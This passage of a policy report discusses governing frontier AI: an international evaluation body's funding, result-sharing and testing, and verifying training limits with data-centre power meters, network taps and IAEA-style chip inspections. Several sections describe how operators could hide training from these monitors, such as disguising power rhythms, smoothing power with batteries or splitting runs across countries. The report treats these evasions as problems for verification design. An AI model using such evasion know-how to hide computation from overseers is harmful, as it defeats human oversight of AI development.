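### Appointments, money and results

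After the Bustani affair, an obvious precaution is to make the director hard to remove. Members could appoint the director for a single fixed term, so that he or she doesn't have to please governments to win a second one. Dismissal could require a two-thirds vote and a tribunal's finding of misconduct. These rules would also keep an incompetent director in office longer.

Thirty members could afford a serious institution if they shared the cost. By Merchant's figures, the British institute spends the equivalent of A$132 million a year, which would be A$4.4 million per member if split equally. That is still almost 60 per cent of what Australia spends on its own institute, so members would probably pay according to the size of their economies, as they do at the UN. A country that paid a quarter of the budget could then threaten to withhold A$33 million. Capping each member's share would reduce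 this threat, as would a reserve large enough to replace the biggest contribution for a year or two.

Developers could also fund the body. Charging them for each test would give it a reason to please them, as credit rating agencies have a reason to please the companies they rate. A flat annual levy would be safer, provided that developers could not choose their testers or stop paying after a bad result.

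Members are also likely to disagree about spending. Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations before the UN dialogue in July, governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A body that spent everything on testing frontier models might lose the support of states that joined to train their own experts.

Deciding who sees the results is more delicate. Suppose a test before release finds that a model can break into a widely used banking system. If thirty governments receive the full transcript, any of them could leak it or use the attack. News of the finding could also move the developer's share price. If only the developer receives the transcript, the members have paid for a test without learning what it found.

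A reasonable compromise would give all members a short answer to the question they had agreed to ask, such as whether the model exceeded a stated capability threshold. The body would archive the transcripts and share them only with the developer. It could release details of a security flaw after a fixed delay, long enough to repair it. The developer could ask for a correction but should have no veto.

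The body must also either test models itself or accredit others to do so. The OPCW does some of each. Its own laboratory prepares samples and sets regular examinations for national laboratories, and more than twenty have qualified. When a real sample needs analysis, the OPCW sends portions to at least two of them, along with control samples whose contents it knows.

An AI body could copy much of this. It could send two accredited institutes the model under test and a copy with a planted flaw. If an institute missed the flaw, the members would know to give its clean report less weight. Developers would first have to supply the weights or let the body's staff alter a copy on the developers' machines, and few are likely to volunteer.

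Having two institutes test each model would catch more of the dangerous ones. If each institute detects 80 per cent of dangerous models and their mistakes are independent, only 4 per cent will get past both. But if each also wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe models, almost 10 per cent of safe models will be flagged by at least one. The body would need a third institute, or its own laboratory, to settle disagreements.

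### One institution or a network

Konstantinos Komaitis, a writer on internet governance, supports the Call's demand for testing but doubts that the world needs a new central institution. He thinks the immediate problem is that too few organisations can test frontier AI independently, so governments depend on companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies. He wants to build testing capacity in many countries and then connect it.

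His model is the internet, which no single organisation runs. One body develops its technical standards, regional registries manage its number resources, and another body coordinates its names. Internet security developed similarly. After the Morris worm disrupted large parts of the internet in 1988, the United States set up a coordination centre for such emergencies, but it never became a world authority. Different countries and industries formed their own response teams, and from 1990 a forum let them share what they learned.

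Komaitis argues that an evaluator in Nairobi may notice risks in local languages or public services that one in Silicon Valley would miss. The joint tests in Kiswahili support his argument. He accepts that a network needs common standards, secure ways to share information, accreditation and controlled access to models. Governments at the Paris meeting in November also leaned towards a network rather than a new institution. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Call but relies on national authorities, independent evaluators and the existing network. Its commitments on evaluation do not include a new institution.

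The internet comparison is weakest on access. A response team in 1990 could examine the computers of its own university or company, but an AI institute has to examine a model that belongs to someone else, usually in another country. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, and this concentration favours a central body. Twenty institutes dealing with five developers would need 100 access agreements, while one body would need five. Security also favours a central body. If every institute had a 1 per cent chance each year of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak among twenty would be about 18 per cent.

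A central body could also do things that would be difficult for a network. Its staff would have international immunity, while a national institute's staff answer to their own government. A treaty could name it to receive declarations and complaints. Someone also has to decide that a model has crossed a threshold and call the states together, and a central body could do that.

Still, a single institution is easier to capture than a network. The Bustani vote removed the head of the only organisation of its kind, whereas a government that wanted to silence twenty institutes would have to put pressure on each. Using different methods also improves the tests. The 4 per cent figure depends on institutes making different mistakes, which is less likely if one headquarters writes all the methods. However, a network offers little protection against pressure on developers. When the White House asked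 American companies in September to hold models back from Britain, it could as easily have asked them to hold models back from every institute in the world.

It would probably be better for a small central body to negotiate access, check the quality of laboratories and report to members, while national institutes do most of the testing. This would give Komaitis most of what he wants. He would still object if the central body could overrule the institutes, so the institutes should be free to publish dissenting results.

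### If neither power joined

A body without the United States and China could do little to monitor the training of frontier models. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States accounts for roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China for roughly 15 per cent. Even if every other country joined, the members would have only about 10 per cent of that computing power. The body could not visit the places where companies train frontier models, count the chips there, or learn of a model that a developer kept for internal use.

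BetaKit reports that at a June meeting in Ottawa, a policy adviser told other experts that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development. It also quotes an advocate who had recently visited California and met people at frontier companies who wanted middle powers to act because they did not trust their own government to do so. Some of these people might report safety violations to a neutral body. The body's headquarters agreement would prevent the host country's courts from obtaining their names, but it could not protect them from dismissal or prosecution at home.

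The body could still test open-weight models and commercially available AI products, and name the ones that failed. If its members bought only AI systems that had passed its tests, developers would have a reason to cooperate, whatever their governments thought of the institution.

The European Commission could give the body's staff deeper access to AI models by appointing them as outside experts under the AI Act. They would have no commercial contracts with developers to declare. Confidentiality rules might prevent them from sharing their findings with the body's non-European members, so the EU would have to settle what they could share before other countries paid for the work.

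Bringing states together would still be useful without the two powers, though in a more limited way. If tests showed that a newly released model could find flaws in hospital software, the members could not recall the model, but they could repair their hospitals' systems before criminals exploited the flaws. To do so, they would need the test results within days.

Washington might try to stop even a neutral evaluation body. Neither the United States nor China belongs to the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and in 2025 the American government sanctioned the court's prosecutor and several of its judges. The court's headquarters agreement with the Netherlands did not protect them from American law, which can cut people off from banks and technology companies anywhere. The court later decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German open-source alternative. An AI body that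 might anger Washington should from the outset use software and cloud services that an American order could not shut off, although avoiding American chips would still be hard.

Powers that stay out of an international body at first sometimes join later. China joined the IAEA in 1984, 27 years after the agency was founded, although the United States and the Soviet Union had been members from the start. A new evaluation body could leave seats open for both frontier powers and invite their scientists to observe its tests. It should also settle its voting rules before either power joins, because a late member with most of the world's compute would be in a strong position to demand a veto.

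## Hosting monitoring equipment and data centres

An international evaluation body can test the models that developers bring to it, but finding out how much computing went into them also requires instruments at the sites where the chips run. States without nuclear weapons have hosted arms control instruments for more than fifty years, and the Lowy Institute bases much of its case for an Australian role on that record.

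### How the nuclear test network works

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs the International Monitoring System, which will have 337 facilities in 89 countries when complete. CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* lists four kinds of station, plus 16 laboratories that analyse radioactive samples:

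| Kind of station | Planned number | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 (50 primary, 120 auxiliary) | Shock waves in the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the ocean |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sounds in the atmosphere |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and gases in the air |

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gives coordinates for each monitoring station, and surveyors choose the exact spot. A contractor builds the station, the CTBTO certifies that it meets the specifications, and a local institution operates it under contract. The equipment sits in enclosures with tamper detectors, and the station adds a digital signature to its data so that CTBTO staff in Vienna can tell if somebody has altered a reading during transmission.

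The data travel over a closed network to the International Data Centre in Vienna. A shock wave reaches different stations at different times, and analysts use the differences to work out where and when it started. According to a CTBTO factsheet (2026), all states that have signed the treaty receive the location, time, depth and magnitude of a suspected explosion within hours. They can also get the raw data. Results from the radionuclide stations come later because the wind has to carry the gas to them.

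*Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) explains that member states, not the CTBTO, must judge whether anyone has broken the treaty. A country with no monitoring station gets the same data as Australia, but it needs its own experts to make much use of them. Norway relies on NORSAR, a research institute that gives the government more detailed assessments than the CTBTO is allowed to provide.

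The CTBTO's network for detecting nuclear tests is expensive. The organisation's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) puts total spending since 1997 at about $3.1 billion, of which only 18 per cent went on installing and upgrading stations. Hosts also pay to run the auxiliary seismic stations. By July 2023, 50 of the 89 host states had signed agreements with the organisation on practical matters such as customs clearance for spare parts. A network of AI monitors would need similar agreements, and the meters would probably be a small part of its cost.

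### What states without nuclear weapons contributed

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty the two powers signed later that year left underground tests legal. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on what arms control can teach AI governance, uses the dispute over inspections to show that governments decide for political reasons how much doubt they can accept.

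Sweden did much to solve the technical problem. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts how two Swedish defence researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, left a 1973 meeting of experts convinced that occasional meetings would lead nowhere. In 1976 Sweden proposed a permanent group to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, which set up the Group of Scientific Experts that July. A Swede chaired it, a Norwegian was its scientific secretary, and American and Soviet scientists took part.

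The group ran three global trials, mainly using natural earthquakes so that no one had to explode a bomb. In 1984, stations sent basic measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, mostly over the world weather services' telecommunications network. In 1991 they also sent full recordings, and trial data centres in Canberra, Stockholm, Moscow and Arlington, Virginia, analysed them. The third trial began in 1995, while governments were still negotiating the treaty, and tested a prototype of the central data centre. The negotiators could therefore base the seismic part of the treaty on a system that scientists had already tried.

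Norway contributed a site for monitoring Soviet nuclear tests. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, describes a 1968 agreement under which the United States paid to build and run a large array of seismometers in south-eastern Norway, where the geology was good for recording the tests. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, says that researchers compared the array's recordings with American and Soviet test records after the Cold War and found that it had registered every test. Norway's NATO membership and the American funding did not make the recordings less accurate. In 2000 the array became the first certified facility in the nuclear test ban treaty's monitoring network.

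Australia's main contribution in 1996 was diplomatic. The Geneva conference worked by consensus, so India was able to block the finished treaty. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which needed only a majority to adopt it and did so on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. Australia had also worked on the treaty's content. Its proposals included a list of primary seismic stations, according to the contents page of SIPRI's *Implementing the Comprehensive Test Ban*.

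Australia's 21 facilities are the third most of any country. The Lowy Institute points out that they cover parts of the Indian and Southern Oceans and Antarctic territory, where few other countries could host a station. This geographic advantage would not carry over to AI, because a data centre in Australia is no better placed than one in Chile for detecting activity in Texas.

### What the network found in North Korea

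The CTBTO's monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. In 2006, when the network was about 60 per cent complete, 22 seismic stations registered the first test, according to the Arms Control Association, and a radionuclide station in Yellowknife, Canada, also detected it. In 2013, 94 seismic stations and two infrasound stations registered the third test, and the CTBTO sent data to its members before North Korea announced the test. More than 100 stations contributed to the analysis of the largest test, in September 2017.

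Location estimates also improved. The CTBTO (2013) placed the 2006 test within an area of 880 square kilometres, the 2009 test within 265 and the 2013 test within 181. More stations accounted for part of the improvement, but North Korea's explosions were also getting bigger, which made them easier to detect. Chalmers and Wingo cite an American estimate that a state wanting to be 90 per cent sure of evading the seismic network would have to keep an underground test below the equivalent of 100 tons of conventional explosive.

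Seismic data can show that an explosion took place, but only radioactivity proves that it was nuclear. A month after North Korea's 2013 test, the CTBTO had found no gas it could attribute to the explosion. Stations in Takasaki, Japan, and Ussuriysk, Russia, later detected radioactive xenon.

Inspectors could look for further evidence on site, but only once the treaty is in force. By July 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it. Nine of the 44 states that must ratify it had not done so: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Even with the treaty in force, an inspection would need 30 votes on a 51-member council. The organisation is already preparing for inspections, and chose Namibia to host a full-scale exercise in 2026, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*.

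The United States and China, the two powers with frontier AI companies, both accept the worldwide monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and the United States even donates software to it. But they are also among the nine states that must still ratify the treaty before it can enter into force and allow on-site inspections. If they took the same approach to AI, other states could probably get agreement on monitoring equipment long before they got agreement on inspections.

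### What a host can observe at a data centre

A government has legal authority over every data centre on its territory, even if a foreign company owns the chips. It can set conditions before construction begins, meter the electricity and require the operator to report. According to theCUBE Research, the European Union already requires any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed power for computing equipment to report every year to a central database. That is enough power for only about 500 H100 chips. The reports cover energy performance, not what the chips compute, but the requirement shows that governments can make even quite small sites report.

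Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors compare data centres with their design plans, as they already do at nuclear facilities. This could reveal a hidden room full of undeclared chips. Cameras could then show whether anyone removed chips or tampered with the monitoring equipment. Customs officers can count imported chips, but checking that none came in undeclared would require the manufacturers' sales records.

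The host can also monitor the network links. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a tap on every wire that carries data between a group of chips and the outside world. The tap computes a hash, a short code that would be different if anyone altered the data. An auditor can later ask the operator for the original data from a particular hour and check that it produces the same code. The host would hold proof of what passed through the wires without having read it.

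Taps could also help to enforce limits on the speed of the connections between chips. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would allow such limits, because chips training a large model together have to exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions.

### Identifying training from electricity use

The Lowy Institute wants Australia to test power monitoring. It cites *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), in which Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering seventeen open-weight language models and twenty-five other kinds of work.

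Training is recognisable because the chip briefly draws less power at the end of each step. The chip first runs the model on some examples and calculates how to improve it, then updates the model's parameters. The update depends more on moving data in and out of memory than on calculation, so it uses less power. Gargiulo and Kulp fitted a statistical classifier to identify first whether the chip was doing AI work, and then whether that work was training or answering queries. It was right 97 per cent of the time on models that had not been used to fit it.

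Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested the classifier on each disguise after fitting it to examples of the others. It still detected at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth it detected 48 to 88 per cent, and an extra rule raised that to at least 98 per cent. They do not present this as a full test against a determined cheat, who could design a disguise to beat this particular classifier.

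The experiment also used one chip and fairly small models, and each recording contained a single kind of work. A real site might have 100,000 chips doing many jobs at once, but a verifier could monitor a small random sample of them. If a secret training run occupied a tenth of the chips, 50 probes placed at random would have a 99.5 per cent chance of monitoring at least one chip used in the run. But the operator could see which chips had probes and move the training to others, so the verifier would have to fit identical sealed boxes to every chip and leave most of the boxes empty.

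Metering the whole building would be simpler. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect large training runs from a site's total power use. Chips in such a run calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Chips serving users have no common rhythm. The method follows the rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down, and needs only two meter readings a second.

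In simulations where the operator did not try to hide training, the method detected it in at least 96 per cent of five-minute recordings and gave false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings without a main training run. A day has 288 of these recordings, so a site without such a run would set off about three false alarms a day. The method works much better when applied to a whole day at once, catching at least 87 per cent of runs that used the best disguise Kimpson and colleagues found, with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. In small experiments, training an equally good model with that disguise took between 93 and 267 per cent more compute. If the same were true of a frontier run, an operator would need roughly two to four times as many chips, or as much time, to hide it.

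The whole-building results all come from simulated power data, which is the study's greatest weakness. The meter also detects a rhythm in power use rather than AI training directly, so other machinery with a similar cycle could trigger it. A large enough battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm, but a host state could require operators to declare such equipment and send engineers to look for it.

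A power meter could also help limit how much computing an operator can hide, which matters more for a pledge that allows training up to a threshold. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026), by the same three researchers, derives an upper bound on hidden computing from a site's power readings. Suppose a site uses 100 megawatt-hours in a day, and the declared work could plausibly have used 80 to 95. Up to 20 megawatt-hours could then have gone on something else. If the verifier re-ran some of the declared work and narrowed the range to 93 to 95, that limit would fall to 7 megawatt-hours.

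Local engineers would be useful for much of this work. Kimpson found that a monitor using a short reference recording from a single day wrongly flagged 29 per cent of ordinary work on other days. Someone would therefore have to witness honest recordings over several sessions, then keep testing the monitor with known training runs. A local team could do this more cheaply than inspectors who had to fly in each time.

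### The large hosts and their suppliers' terms

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have some of the largest data-centre plans of any non-frontier states. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes these plans as of October 2025. G42, an Emirati company close to the government, was building a campus called Stargate UAE, where American companies including OpenAI and Oracle were expected to run the AI systems. The first phase was due to open in 2026 with about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, these chips would perform roughly 10²⁰ operations a second and reach the pledge's limit of 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

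Under a preliminary agreement, the United Arab Emirates could reportedly import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with four-fifths going to American companies operating there. In Saudi Arabia, state-owned Humain planned to start with 18,000 GB300 chips and reach 6.6 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. The US government had not yet authorised the advanced chips for the Stargate UAE data centre project, and nobody had disclosed a licence for Humain's first shipment.

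Chavez expected the American export licences for both countries to ban Chinese technology and staff from the sites, require logs that auditors could check, and give the United States a right to inspect. An earlier partnership between Microsoft and G42 was subject to American conditions. Microsoft runs its own cloud inside G42's buildings, a joint committee reviews compliance, and disputes go to arbitration in London rather than to an Emirati court.

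These terms mainly protect American technology from China, and were not written to check what American companies train. They could still complicate an international agreement. A ban on Chinese staff might keep out a Chinese member of an inspection team, while American officials could go in. The Emirates could meter the site's electricity under their own law, but the American companies running the systems would hold most of the logs. Before any agreement took effect, Washington would probably have to change the licences to allow the agreed inspectors in.

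Hosts must also consider whether strict rules would drive investment away. According to interface, a European think tank, OpenAI paused its British data centre project in April 2026, citing electricity prices and uncertainty about regulation, and also scaled back its plans in Norway. If only one country required meters, it might lose the next project to a neighbour. Developers would have fewer places to avoid the requirement if several hosts introduced it together.

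Australia is a smaller host, with 160 data centres and 90 more in development. The Lowy Institute proposes that the Australian government support voluntary pilots in which operators install monitoring equipment and let researchers study the results. These pilots could provide measurements from a real site, which the study of whole buildings lacks.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A nuclear explosion sends signals across borders, so Japan could help to prove, without any access to North Korea, that the country had tested a bomb. Computing sends out very little that a distant country could use. Chips exchange most of their data inside the building, and measuring a site's power use from outside requires the electricity company's help. Koopmanschap and Barten note that even a site drawing 10 megawatts does not stand out from other data centres of similar size, and that an operator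 can generate its own power off the grid.

Each host therefore matters far more for monitoring AI than for monitoring nuclear tests. If one host had tampered with its data in 2013, 93 other seismic stations would still have registered the explosion. A data centre might have only one meter, and its host may want to protect the investment. The digital signatures and tamper detectors used in the nuclear network would help, and the international body could install a second meter that sends its readings directly to headquarters.

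A cap on AI training is also harder to define by what instruments can detect. Any nuclear explosion breaks the test ban, and xenon can confirm that one has occurred. An AI developer may train as much as it likes below the limit, so a verifier who detects training must still show that it exceeded the limit. Timing also matters more, because a government might stop a forbidden training run halfway through, whereas a nuclear test is over before anyone can respond. Daley cautions that detecting a run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. At a site that could reach the limit in twelve days, annual reports like those the EU collects would come far too late.

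A network of hosts is weak mainly because most frontier training takes place elsewhere. Meters in every country except the United States and China would cover only about a tenth of the computing power of the largest AI supercomputers. The hosts' share would matter more if those two countries agreed to a cap, because a company that wanted to exceed it might rent chips abroad. Daley therefore expects even a bilateral agreement to depend on cooperation from other states with chips and cloud services.

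States that host monitoring equipment would also have to share their readings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that developers may become able to combine small groups of chips for large training runs. Suppose a company divided a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations equally among data centres in five countries. Each host would see only 3 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the limit. A central office that received readings from all five could notice that the sites were training at the same time and exchanging data, and could ask the company to explain.

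Hosts could start developing such a system before an agreement exists, as the Group of Scientific Experts did. Daley considers the group an imperfect model because its work took two decades and built on an existing arms control process, while AI would need much shorter rounds of testing. A first round might compare power meters at a few willing data centres in Australia, Norway and the Emirates during declared training runs. American and Chinese scientists should take part from the beginning and analyse the same readings separately. The 1991 trial had data centres in both Moscow and Arlington, so neither superpower had to rely on the other's analysis.

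## Supplying third-party inspectors

Meters can show that a data centre is drawing more power than its declared work requires, but inspectors have to go inside to find out why. Non-frontier states could supply some of those inspectors. The best-known third-party inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari.

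### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards are the measures the IAEA uses to check that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept them on all its nuclear material. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein et al., 2026) traces the idea to the UN General Assembly's first resolution, which called for inspections in January 1946. An American report two months later warned that inspections would not be enough if governments otherwise remained free to exploit atomic energy as they liked.

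The state first declares to the agency how each nuclear plant is designed, how much material it holds and in what form, and then reports any changes. The operator must also count its stock periodically and submit an itemised list.

The agency uses these reports to draw up a balance for each plant. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships out 80. It should have 520 left. If the count finds 517, three kilograms are unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen them, but plants handle powders and liquids that stick in pipes and are hard to measure exactly. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so it would want an explanation but would not assume theft.

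Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again at each visit. An inspector who has checked a container can seal it and check only the seal next time. The agency's traditional metal seals have random scratches inside, which staff photograph before use. When a seal comes back to Vienna, they compare it with the photograph to make sure nobody has swapped it for a copy. Cameras record whether anyone moved or opened a container between visits.

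Inspectors compare the operator's books with the state's reports, count items, and weigh or sample some of them. Routine inspections cover only agreed points in declared plants. In the 1980s Iraq exploited this by running part of a secret weapons programme at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors visited regularly.

The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that more than 140 states have in force. It requires them to report on related activities, such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors may go anywhere on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for an inspection. They can also visit other places to resolve a question, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium.

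About once a year, the agency reaches a conclusion about the state as a whole. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how analysts compare three kinds of information: what the state reports, what inspectors find, and what other sources show, including news reports, scientific papers and tips from other governments. For a state without the Additional Protocol, the agency will conclude at most that declared material stayed in peaceful use. With the protocol, it can conclude that all nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, which means it has found no sign of a hidden programme.

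These rules would be a stronger precedent for AI if they applied to the leading nuclear powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the United States and China to accept safeguards, because it recognises them as nuclear-weapon states. Each has offered the agency access to some civil plants, but chooses which ones and may withdraw them. Inspectors of frontier AI would have to start with these two states, the most powerful in the world.

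The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent in this respect because it binds all its members alike. OPCW inspectors monitored the United States as it destroyed its chemical weapons, finishing in 2023. But American law lets the president refuse an inspection requested by another member if it might threaten national security, an exception the convention does not contain.

### Recruiting inspectors and refusing them

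IAEA inspectors apply for their jobs as individuals. The agency's statute puts competence and integrity first and geographical spread second, and forbids staff to take instructions from any government. A state contributes mainly by educating suitable people and letting them leave to work for the agency. The agency also trains young graduates from developing countries, and an AI inspectorate could do the same for graduates from countries like Kenya that lack the computing power to train specialists themselves.

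States may refuse individual nuclear inspectors. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends the state each candidate's name, nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to reply. The Additional Protocol makes refusal a little harder, because the IAEA can treat an inspector as accepted if the state does not object within three months. A state can withdraw its acceptance later. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the IAEA's board.

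Iran used this right in September 2023 to exclude several inspectors. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, said they were about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. He condemned the decision, but the safeguards agreement allowed it.

The same right could do more damage in AI, where few people have worked on a frontier training run and most of them did so at American or Chinese companies. Suppose an inspectorate employed 40 such engineers, 30 of them from American companies. If China refused all 30, the remaining ten would have to cover every Chinese site. One partial remedy comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a state cannot object to anyone on an inspection team once the OPCW has notified it of the inspection. An AI agreement could also limit how many inspectors each state may refuse.

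Pay is another obstacle. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They add that the OPCW already loses expertise because it limits staff to seven years of service. But an AI inspectorate could use electronics technicians for some tasks, such as counting chips and checking seals. A team of 80 technicians at $130,000 and 20 engineers at $500,000 would cost about $20 million a year in salaries, compared with $50 million if all 100 were engineers. The engineers would need to sell any shares in their former employers, and might have to wait before going back to work for them.

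### Who inspected whom in past agreements

In most arms control agreements, the parties have inspected each other. At an April 2026 research event organised by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, several teams analysed the centre's database of such agreements. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements from 1959 to 2015. (Andersson Sundén and colleagues, using the same database, count 33 agreements.) The parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements.

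Inspection arrangements vary more in agreements with more members. The parties inspected each other under 53 per cent of the mechanisms, a body created by the agreement inspected them under 26 per cent, and an existing outside body under 21 per cent. One reason to use a separate body is that setting up one inspectorate is much easier than arranging visits between every pair of members, and 30 states form 435 pairs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also argue that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

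A state can demand a challenge inspection when it suspects another of cheating. Institutional bodies run nine of the 13 challenge-inspection mechanisms in the data, but only 21 per cent of all mechanisms. This suggests that states prefer an outsider for the most contentious visits.

The numbers are weaker evidence than they look because the database counts every mechanism that an agreement provided for equally, whether or not anyone used it. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, for example. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states tend not to request one when the suspect's patron is a great power.

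Many of the 61 two-party mechanisms come from treaties between Washington and Moscow, so they are not independent cases either. The two countries' 1991 treaty on long-range weapons alone had a 74-page inspection protocol. The figure of 58 out of 61 may therefore largely reflect the habits of these two rivals. It cannot show whether third-party inspectors would have done better or worse, because the two hardly tried them. The counts also don't distinguish inspectors by nationality, so they provide no evidence that anyone trusted Swedish inspectors more than Canadian ones.

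Non-frontier states have a reason to care about the form of any AI agreement. Precedent suggests that if the United States and China made a deal with no other members, they would send their own inspectors. A wider agreement would probably give other states more opportunity to supply them.

### What inspectors would do in a data centre

Krawec compared 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible equivalents for AI. The closest match to the itemised list of nuclear material is a hardware inventory report, which a company or data-centre operator would send confidentially to an international authority. It would list chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec considers such reports unlikely in the near future because no authority yet has the power to demand them.

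With such a report, inspectors could draw up a balance for chips. Suppose a site starts the year with 10,000, receives 2,000 and returns 300 faulty ones to the manufacturer. It should have 11,700. If inspectors count 11,640, then 60 are missing. Chips have serial numbers and, unlike nuclear material, do not collect in pipes, so the operator could not blame measurement error. Even 60 missing chips might matter a great deal, because the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban any concentration equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored sites.

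Inspectors could seal the server cases so they don't have to recount every chip at the next visit, but technicians regularly open servers to repair them. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about half of them due to faults in the chips or their memory. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 25 such faults a day. Many need only a restart, but inspectors would have to witness repairs and replace broken seals so often that some would probably need to live nearby.

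Resident inspectors have a precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and checked the vehicles that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. Inspectors at a data centre's gate could likewise check that no chips leave without being declared.

Even a complete chip count would not show what the chips are doing, so inspectors would also have to read logs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips do and shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the logs convincingly explain 90 per cent, the remaining 7.2 million would be enough for about 10²⁵ operations at 40 per cent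 of peak speed. Ten such months would reach the pledge's limit of 10²⁶, so inspectors would need to add up the unexplained hours from month to month.

Because the inspected company writes the logs, inspectors would need to check them against power readings, staff interviews and re-runs of the declared work. Judging whether a log is plausible would take far more expertise than checking a seal. An inspectorate could manage with a few specialists only if they were free to travel between sites.

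Inspectors would also need to know where to go. Krawec suggests a public database modelled on the IAEA's, which automatically collects news, scientific papers and other open material twice a day for analysts to check. An AI version could cover chip shipments, company announcements and research papers. It is the easiest of Krawec's main proposals to carry out because it doesn't need any company's consent. A group of non-frontier states could pay for it now and later hand it to an inspectorate.

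### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. The IAEA calculates its sample sizes with the formula n = N(1 − β^(1/d)), where n is the number of items to check, N is the number of items on the site, d is the number of altered items, and β is the accepted chance of missing all the altered items.

If inspectors check n of the N chips at random, each altered chip has a 1 − n/N chance of going unchecked. The chance that all d altered chips go unchecked is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. This approximation slightly overstates the chance of missing every altered chip, so the formula gives a somewhat larger sample than necessary.

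Suppose inspectors visit a site with 10,000 chips, some of which the operator may have replaced with dummies. The inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of missing every dummy, and each check takes ten minutes.

| Chips replaced | Chips to check | Inspector-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 295 | about 50 |
| 17 | about 1,620 | about 270 |
| 10 | about 2,590 | about 430 |
| 1 | 9,500 | about 1,580 |

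Two inspectors working eight hours a day could finish the first job in just over three days, while the third would take them almost four weeks. The second row represents an operator who has removed just enough H100s to exceed the draft treaty's limit of 16.

The number of chips inspectors must check depends on the computing limit in the agreement. If the limit is 10²⁶ operations, an operator would need about 7,900 H100s to reach it in a year. If all of them were taken from a single site with 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to check only 38 chips there to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that some were missing. If the limit is 10²⁴, an operator would need only 79 chips, and inspectors would have to check about 3,700. A stricter limit may be safer, but it requires many more inspectors.

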